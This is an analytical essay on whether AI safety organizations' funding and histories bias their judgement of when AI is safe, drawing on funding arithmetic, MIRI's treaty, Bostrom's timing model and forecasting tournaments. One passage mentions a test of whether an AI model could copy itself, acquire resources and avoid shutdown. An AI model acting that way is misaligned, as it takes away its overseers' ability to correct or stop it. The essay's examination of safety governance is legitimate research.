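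| | Funder's assets | Yearly grants | Group's share | Group's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | $10 billion | $500 million | 2% | $10 million |
| Restriction in force | $5.8 billion | $290 million | 3% | $8.7 million |
| Restriction lifted | $10 billion | $500 million | 0.5% | $2.5 million |

The restriction costs the funder $4.2 billion and the group $1.3 million a year, even though the group now gets a larger share of the grants. Lifting it gives the funder its $4.2 billion back but costs the group another $6.2 million a year. Both therefore have a financial reason to oppose the restriction at the start, but only the group has a financial reason to keep it once it exists.

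The result at the start depends heavily on the funder's portfolio. If a fraction *a* of its assets is in AI shares and those shares lose a fraction *d* of their value, its grants shrink to 1 − *ad* of what they were, or 0.58 in this case. The group then gains only if its share of the grants rises by a factor of more than 1/0.58, from 2 percent to above about 3.45 percent. But if the funder owned no AI shares, the restriction would raise the group's income from $10 million to $15 million, as the critics suspect. With the other figures unchanged, the group gains whenever AI shares make up less than about 56 percent of the funder's assets. The critics' charge therefore applies better to groups funded by the field's older money, from Facebook and Skype, than to those funded by the new money from Anthropic.

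Whether the group gains when the restriction ends depends largely on why it is lifted. During the restriction, the group gets 3 percent of $290 million, so afterwards it would need 1.74 percent of $500 million to receive the same amount. If its share went back to 2 percent, it would gain from lifting. That might happen if legislators repealed the restriction under pressure from industry, because the danger would remain and a worried funder would still want the group's work. The share is most likely to collapse when AI has become safe and there is less work left to do, so the group's financial interest in keeping the restriction is strongest when it would be correct to find that AI is ready.

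### Who gains, and when

A charitable foundation gains by having more to give away, because its donors cannot take the money back. A foundation that funds many causes also has reasons unrelated to AI to dislike a restriction that shrinks its endowment. For example, Coefficient could have to cut its global health grants if its donors' AI shares crashed. But the people who run a foundation's AI program are in much the same position as the groups they support. Their program grows when the danger seems large, and it might shrink after a certification of readiness even if the foundation as a whole became richer.

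Whether an organization would gain depends on what it does. An evaluator may gain from a restriction that requires regular testing, and could keep that work after the restriction ends if the new rules still required tests. A campaign group may find it harder to raise money once it has won its restriction, but easier if the restriction comes under attack. A condition that requires proof of safety creates demand for a technical research group's work until somebody meets the condition. The Future of Life Institute, which still has money from one very large gift, has less financial reason than any of these groups to care how long a restriction lasts.

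The interests of individual staff depend mostly on what other jobs they could get. A restriction that made AI companies shrink would leave machine learning researchers with fewer jobs to move to. It could also hold down pay at the nonprofits, because mission-driven employers have to pay more when profitable ones compete hard for the same people, as Besley and Ghatak show. Lifting the restriction would reverse both effects. But for people who specialize in enforcing AI rules, a restriction creates jobs as regulators and monitors, and lifting it abolishes many of them. Some employees would do well while their employer did badly, for example by moving from a nonprofit with falling grants to a new government agency.

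The effect on an expert's reputation is harder to measure. An expert who has spent years warning that AI is unsafe will get less attention once people agree that it is safe. The same expert could earn considerable credit by being the first prominent critic to call a system safe, but only if it then caused no disaster. Mistakenly approving a system would probably damage a reputation far more than mistakenly delaying one, because the harm from delay would be spread over millions of people who never learned what they had missed. This gives even experts with no financial stake a reason to prefer delay.

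### Does AI profit pay for AI alarm?

Kevin Bass, posting as kevinnbass, argues that Anthropic and AI safety groups benefit each other in a loop. In his account, Anthropic's growth enriches Good Ventures, and Good Ventures funds both evaluators such as METR and groups such as the Tarbell Center, which publishes articles about AI danger in mainstream newspapers and magazines. He says the alarm makes Anthropic's models seem more powerful and builds support for regulation that Anthropic could dominate. Anthropic's shares then rise, which enriches Good Ventures further. Bass concludes that the groups have too much at stake to let Anthropic fail and that METR is effectively on its payroll.

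The early steps are plausible. A richer foundation can pay for more evaluators and more articles, and the public would probably hear more about AI danger as a result. But "payroll" is the wrong word, because Anthropic can't dismiss a foundation's grantees for work it dislikes, as an employer could. A grantee would also lose little by upsetting investors. In the example above, a harsh report that lowered the value of the funder's AI shares by 1 percent would cost the group about $70,000 a year out of $10 million. Only a collapse in the shares would seriously hurt the group, and a single evaluation is unlikely to cause one.

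The weakest step in the argument is the claim that alarm in turn raises share prices. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times on 5 December 2026 that AI companies profit from panics about AI. Her main example is a recent Monday when a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a form of encryption that protects much online banking. Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation that morning, before the research paper appeared, and the company's shares jumped. Parekh (2026) describes these events in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic* but is inclined to disagree with her conclusion. One day's trading is not enough to tell how much of the rise came from fear and how much from apparent evidence that AI had become much more capable.

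Bass also says the groups cannot let Anthropic fail, yet he warns that they may keep raising the alarm until American AI slows down. These claims are incompatible because a real slowdown would probably destroy much of the wealth that funds the groups' warnings. The loop can continue only if the warnings never lead to a severe restriction, or if they lead to one that helps Anthropic.

The second possibility is serious because it is the old bargain between Baptists and bootleggers. Suppose that instead of a ban, legislators imposed a licensing rule that kept out new competitors and raised the value of the funder's AI shares by 20 percent. In the example, the funder's yearly grants would rise to $570 million, and the group's 3 percent would be worth $17.1 million. The funder, the group and the company would all gain from the rule and lose when it ended. Critics who worry about permanent restrictions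 should therefore worry most about rules that established AI companies can accept. The loop is much less likely to produce a ban on superintelligence, which would directly hurt those companies' prospects.

### Or does it buy restraint?

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism and AI risk, has the opposite worry about the same shareholdings. He finds it hard to trust that people in AI safety care about safety as much as they say, because many of them work or used to work at AI companies and would make money if AI advanced faster. In a brief look at four grant-makers, he found financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund.

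Dickens also makes the less familiar argument that enjoying their work may bias safety researchers against a pause. Many of them trained in machine learning and like doing it, and they often conclude that more machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause could take that work away from them, so Dickens asks whether those who oppose one do so on principle or because it would interrupt their careers. He adds that some people hope advanced AI will let them live forever, which could make them willing to accept a considerable risk to everyone else. He lists his own leanings too, including a tentative guess that the companies' present plans have a two in three chance of ending in catastrophe.

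A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that the danger strongly motivates most of the colleagues he knows, and that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find plenty of it elsewhere. This is a good answer to the suspicion that safety researchers don't care about the danger, but a weaker answer to the milder claim that, among those who do care, a taste for machine learning influences which solution they find convincing.

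Williams (2026) made a similar complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day Anthropic went public. He also thinks the movement is too open to handing the future over to AI. Someone who welcomed that future could favour lifting a restriction early even if they owned no shares in an AI company.

Dickens and Bass disagree less than they appear to. Both imply that people whose wealth comes from AI will fund warnings and research more readily than a ban that would wipe out that wealth. They differ on what happens once a restriction exists. Dickens's argument implies that shareholders will be tempted to call AI ready too soon if the restriction has depressed AI shares, while the loop implies that they will want to keep the restriction too long if it has protected the leading companies from competition. The direction of a shareholder's bias therefore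 depends on how the restriction has affected the shares.

### What a crash would do

AI shares could also fall without any restriction. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) lists questions for a strategy summit in October, with comments from about five people. The first is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, though less obviously than AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

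In the invented example, an 80 percent fall would leave the funder with $4.4 billion and cut its yearly grants to $220 million. The group would get $4.4 million instead of $10 million. To avoid a cut, it would need about 4.5 percent of the funder's grants.

Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" and warns that if those valuations crashed, money for it would shrink just as the need grew. Whether the need would grow depends on what causes the crash. If investors sell because AI has stopped improving, the danger may shrink too, and one of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding would then be worth much less. If they sell because of a catastrophic accident, Stan is right. Chen also mentions that the government could shut Anthropic down in favour of a competitor, which would remove a large source of funding and leave others in control of the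 technology.

Funders could protect their grantees by selling AI shares before any of this happens. Selling would be prudent and would reduce the funders' own conflict of interest, but it would make the grantees' conflict worse. If its funders held no AI shares, the group in the example would gain $5 million a year when the restriction began and lose $12.5 million when it ended. Long grants that a funder could not cancel after a finding of readiness would address the grantees' conflict more directly. Cooley and Ron recommend something similar for relief work, where they think long or irrevocable contracts would let charities report failure without risking their survival.

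A restriction could also last too long without anybody wanting it to. If it can end only when researchers show that AI is safe, somebody has to fund that research during the restriction, when the total grants from the funder in the example are 42 percent lower. AI companies whose valuations had fallen might also cut their safety teams. Unless governments or funders without AI shares made up the difference, the research needed to end the restriction would take longer.

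## Was the AI safety movement once in favour of building superhuman AI?

Part of it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of a ban on superintelligence, started one of the field's first organizations in order to build superintelligence. Critics and defenders of safety organizations both use this history to predict what those organizations would do if AI ever became ready, but their predictions are very different.

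### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s the Extropians, technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other limits of human biology, had a mailing list where people discussed superhuman AI long before the subject was respectable. Yudkowsky, then in his teens, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted to it. In 1998 Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote using technology to enhance humans.

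Yudkowsky later described his outlook at the time in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). He had grown up believing that scientists and engineers were responsible for every rise in living standards, and that people who called for caution usually wanted to regulate a technology out of existence. He still thought this view was partly right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs and causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones. Accelerationists make much the same argument about AI today.

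Yudkowsky recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that in 1997 he also argued that a superintelligence would be moral, a belief that gives little reason to delay building one. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create an AI that could improve itself. The singularity was the expected moment when AI would begin redesigning itself and quickly surpass human intelligence. A mailing list he set up in 2001 included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics, according to the philosopher Émile Torres's Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*.

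### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

His first doubts were about molecular nanotechnology rather than AI. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that it would be easy to defend against weapons built with nanotechnology, and he realized that humanity might not survive them. He decided that AI had to come first, which gave him a new reason to keep going with his existing plan.

By 2000 he was working on how to give an AI a morality, and the institute published his design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He still treated this as insurance against an unlikely problem. His view changed in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have killed everyone. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he writes that he should have refused to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". He also describes how hard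 it was to tell other AI researchers that he wasn't ready to write code, because they respected people who were.

Yudkowsky told this story years afterwards, as a lesson in how clever people fool themselves, so his account may be neater than what happened. But he had changed his mind by December 2004, when he mentioned his past mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences in a message to his mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2004).

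Yudkowsky still meant to build superintelligence once he knew how to make it safe. One person who replied to the 2008 essay, apparently Shane Legg, objected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever put safety first would probably lose the race. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. Yudkowsky did not publicly call for shutting down the computers that train the most powerful AI until 2023.

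### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the general case for putting safety before speed, but it begins with an argument for hurrying. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would therefore seem to need technology to advance as fast as possible.

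Bostrom then showed why this is wrong even on utilitarian grounds. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

This is an argument for developing advanced technology safely, and it doesn't support a permanent ban. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and never developing the technology would do that. But someone who accepted the argument could favour a thousand-year delay in return for a tiny gain in safety. People alive today would find it hard to distinguish that position from permanent opposition.

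The paper includes an exception that became important later. If the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway is what matters, and not the creation of more happy people, speed matters too, because those people may die of old age while they wait.

### Helping to start the companies

The Singularity Institute and its supporters also helped to create the companies they now criticize. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis asked Thiel for money after the event, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded Jaan Tallinn of the danger, and Tallinn invested the following year. Torres reports these details in Salon and also quotes a 2023 post by Sam Altman of OpenAI. In it Altman, partly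 teasing, credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, reports that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, months before they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and in return Holden Karnofsky received a board seat. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, citing ideas about AI safety. Tallinn invested $25 million in Anthropic, whose shares now matter a great deal to the field's donors. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruist leaders invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

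Landau-Taylor is hostile to the movement, but he was there for some of this. He recalls that in 2013 he asked two of its leaders, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether warning people about AI might inspire them to build it. He writes that both agreed it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

The evidence does not support Torres's view that, without the people who warned about AGI, there would plausibly be no race to build it. Open Philanthropy's grant was tiny compared with the $13 billion that OpenAI had received from Microsoft by 2024, and other investors and researchers had their own reasons to pursue AI. But early introductions can matter more than the money involved, and without them DeepMind would at least have had to find its first large investor elsewhere.

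### Three predictions from one history

Defenders of the safety organizations say that people who once hoped to build superintelligence still want the benefits it could bring, so they have good reason to welcome a safe version. On this view, they oppose superintelligence because it is dangerous, and their opposition should end if it becomes safe.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru see the movement's early enthusiasm for superhuman AI as the problem. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements including transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's writing) and effective altruism. They argue that AI companies and their safety-minded critics share a utopian ideology. Instead of pursuing superhuman AI, they think developers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. In Salon, Torres concludes that governments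 should stop listening to people who helped cause the AI race and now offer to manage it.

Accelerationists suspect that the former enthusiasts now oppose building superhuman AI and that no evidence would satisfy them. Landau-Taylor, who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon, complains that advocates of a slowdown can't explain how delay would lead to wiser decisions. He makes an exception only for Yudkowsky's plan to "wait indefinitely" for breakthroughs in making people more intelligent.

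The two groups of critics therefore fear opposite errors. If Torres and Gebru are right, members of the movement might certify a dangerous system because they have always wanted superhuman AI, whereas the accelerationists' view implies that they would refuse to certify a safe one. The current proposals from Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom give some indication of which error is more likely.

### What would end the ban that MIRI wants?

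The Singularity Institute gave up the summits after 2012 and, as the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

They don't want the ban to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, says it can't and shouldn't, because humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and build a flourishing civilization. Another page, *Are you anti-technology?*, lists technologies they support, including nuclear energy and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them.

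They would prefer to use the time to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, until some researchers are clever enough to build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. Such researchers would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget unless it really would. Yudkowsky did not invent this idea to make a ban more acceptable. A reader of his 2008 essay quoted a December 2002 message in which he already wanted research organizations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and thought it would take at least $100 million a year to get started.

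This condition for lifting a restriction is odd because it concerns the people who would build the AI rather than the AI itself. Anyone could test part of it by recording a researcher's predictions and counting how many come true. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what score would be good enough or who would judge it. They also distrust the more obvious route of studying today's models until scientists understand them. They expect partial understanding to come first and to let people build more efficient AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

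The treaty they drafted, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's site, sets no end date for the ban and provides for a review conference every three years. A majority of a 15-member council could change technical limits, such as how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. Ending the ban would require an amendment, which a single country could block. The drafters made amendments hard to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it.

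The draft also defines superintelligence by its capability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A superintelligence would therefore be illegal even if there were excellent proof that it would never do so. The Future of Life Institute's statement is vague, but it does include a condition that a safe system could meet.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a treaty could include a shared plan for resuming AI development. They explain the omission by saying that agreeing on a plan would be an extra difficulty, and countries can agree to stop without one. Leaving it out is a sensible way to get a treaty signed, but governments would later have to negotiate how to resume development, when any one of them could refuse.

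MIRI's own researchers published a more detailed proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a halt until superintelligence can be developed safely, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that the world would lose some beneficial AI in the meantime. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the halt would allow time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, among other things, and a technical body would test new models to update the limits. Fundamental changes would need consensus on an executive council, which at first would consist of the two countries.

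Neither plan gives MIRI or any other nonprofit a vote, which counts against the suspicion that their staff want to control the decision themselves. However, the technical bodies would need experts and might well hire people from the same community.

The defenders are largely right about MIRI's motives, since its leaders still want superintelligence to exist eventually. But the accelerationists are right to worry about the practical result, because a ban that ends only after decades of human enhancement and a unanimous vote would last beyond the lifetimes of most people now debating it.

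### Bostrom's case for launching sooner

Bostrom has moved in the other direction, at least in emphasis. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. It considers only people alive today, a case his 2003 paper treated as an exception. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

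That model compares launching now with never launching. His next one allows people to wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the initial risk of extinction, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best time to launch is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

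or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. If any waiting is worthwhile, the risk remaining at launch works out at (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This is in effect a standard of readiness, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI was to begin with. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
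|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A certifier who followed this model would approve a system with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone if safety were improving by 10 percent a year. At that point, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies about six months of delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, it justifies more than ten million years. The two figures differ almost entirely because they count different people's lives, so two honest certifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI was ready.

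Bostrom adds further complications, such as people caring less about the distant future, which tends to lengthen the wait. In many versions he finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. In a version with safety tests, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk eight times in ten, so a pass does little to distinguish them. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

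He also shares the accelerationists' fear that a pause could become what he calls a "permaban", and thinks the risk is greatest under a strictly enforced international agreement. This could happen without greed or dishonesty. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, they can always wait a few more decades, and others like them will then take their place. He writes that a rule permitting AGI once it met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that the criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

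In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's argument is narrower. In the version posted to an online forum, Bostrom warns that he has left out the effect on humanity's long-term survival. A reply there, apparently also his, adds that he would not endorse this viewpoint as correct all things considered. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his 2014 book, had already recorded that concern for existing people favours speed. Still, Bostrom is a founder of the movement who now publishes arguments for launching superhuman AI despite considerable risk, so it is false that the movement's early enthusiasts all became permanent opponents.

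### What origins can show about readiness

Yudkowsky's history is some evidence that he can give up a public position even when doing so hurts his reputation. But the change took about five years, from his first doubts to the end of 2002, and for much of that time he found new reasons for his old plan. A supporter of a ban could similarly replace each worry that research settled with a new one. Yudkowsky's history doesn't show whether he would do this, because he has only ever changed his mind towards more caution.

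It shows even less about people who came to the field by other routes. Karnofsky, who helped build the field's largest funder, began as a critic of the institute. In 2012 he wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that its main argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers in mainstream AI research before becoming prominent for their warnings about AI. A count of current staff and donors by the year they joined would show how common such routes are. The recent growth in the field's funding suggests that most staff arrived long after the Extropians.

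These later recruits weaken the defenders' argument as well as the critics'. Yudkowsky and Bostrom can point to decades of writing about the good that superintelligence might do, but someone who joined a campaign group in 2025 out of fear of extinction may never have wanted superintelligence.

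## Does their record show biased judgement?

Safety organizations recruit people who already fear AI, so they could overestimate the danger even if money played no part. The best test is to compare their forecasts and verdicts with what happened later, which is now possible for a few of them.

### How a group can lean without being paid

Suppose 1,000 capable people examine the case for AI risk, and 100 find it convincing enough to change careers. A survey of those 100 will show almost unanimous concern, although the other 900 were not persuaded. This happens even if everyone reasons perfectly, and it makes agreement inside a safety organization weak evidence about AI.

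Colleagues add to the effect. A researcher who announces that AI is safer than everyone thought may disappoint friends, some of whom may review her next grant application. Colleagues can also push in the opposite direction, as other AI researchers did when they expected Yudkowsky to be writing code.

In early 2026, the evaluator METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI tools had made their work. The typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, but METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew from its earlier research that people overestimate these gains, and corrected for it. That explanation flatters METR, which also allows that its staff may have overcorrected or may do a different kind of work. If they did correct their answers, even if they overcorrected, they had learned from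 one another to doubt claims about AI's power, which critics would not expect.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results. Some participants read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that the same numbers concerned a ban on carrying handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate partisans disagreed the most. This would be worrying for a field as full of numerate people as AI safety, but attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success.

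*An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right* (Bowes, 2025), a larger project, suggests caution about assuming that strong opinions make people rigid. Researchers with rival theories agreed on their tests in advance and ran two studies with 6,181 participants in total. People counted as rigid if they changed their beliefs less than the evidence warranted. The links between rigidity and political ideology were very small and not fully consistent. Neither study involved people whose careers depended on the answer, so both show at most that safety researchers might be rigid in this way.

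### Eight times the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute collected more direct evidence in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts on a relevant risk and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, estimated the chances of various disasters. The institute paid bonuses for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

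The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The two groups also disagreed about the chance of extinction from any cause, which they put at 6 percent and 1 percent respectively, and few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

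The disagreement was not mainly about whether powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose to 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among AI experts, still a large gap.

Selection probably explains part of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who thought the subject far-fetched had the least reason to stay. The superforecasters were also an imperfect comparison group. Some participants complained of careless answers, and one said the organizers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster.

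The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, their median answer was 5 percent if it asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million if it asked for odds and gave different examples. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities.

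Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation that supports the critics. If the two sides had been weighing evidence impartially, four months of argument should have brought them closer. The researchers suggest that the lack of movement makes more sense if people were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant events, where they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI did make extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

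The first of these findings has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be useful and fairly harmless until it surpasses people, and deadly after that, will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and dire ones for 2100. But that view doesn't explain why the worried participants misjudged other people's opinions. Spending most of their time with people who agree with them would explain it well.

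### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

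Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

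Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so they disagreed mainly because they began from different assumptions, not because they misunderstood each other. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought of the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

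Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants said they would worry less if nobody had found this by 2030, which is the kind of advance commitment Andreessen had asked believers for. The sceptics would worry more if METR did find it, so they were willing to trust a safety organization on a technical matter. On average, though, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

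People in both groups would also shift their views if their own peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is trust, since a respected colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. This is reasonable for each person, but it can make a whole group slow to change its views, because everyone is waiting for someone else to change first.

The wide gap in probabilities may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of mass death. Such sceptics could support a restriction, but they might well disagree with the concerned group about when to end it, because evidence that cut each group's estimate to a tenth would leave the concerned group at 2 percent and the sceptics at about 1 in 10,000.

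### Who was more accurate?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

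| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Safety organizations can fairly cite this as a point in favour of the experts, but it is weakened by climate experts having made the same kind of guess about their own field and been wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable energy would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. In both fields, the experts expected faster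 progress than the superforecasters did, which happened to be more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

Faster progress also does not necessarily mean greater danger. The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk, so people who were very worried about AI had been about as accurate as people who were not. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

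More questions are due for scoring in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

### METR and the slow programmers

METR has published several conclusions about existing AI systems that a group that benefits from alarm about AI would have had reason to avoid publishing. Such conclusions are closer than forecasts to what a certifier would have to produce.

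The best known is a randomized trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The researchers recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

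Many people at METR worry that AI will speed up AI research until nobody can control it. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down made that danger look more distant, and it was also bad publicity for companies selling AI tools. It is the clearest single piece of evidence against the charge of bias, because it helped neither people who want to raise alarm about AI nor people who own shares in AI companies.

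METR's later results have been more alarming. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and reported on it the following February. The returning programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, although both results were consistent with no effect. METR warned that these figures probably understated the time saved. Many programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

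METR's handling of the two trials is not strong evidence of bias. A critic could object that it published an unalarming result in 2025 without such warnings, then explained away another in 2026, but programmers in the second trial described the problem themselves. One said he avoided any task that would take him 20 hours without AI and two with it. METR also called its new data only very weak evidence for the size of any speedup.

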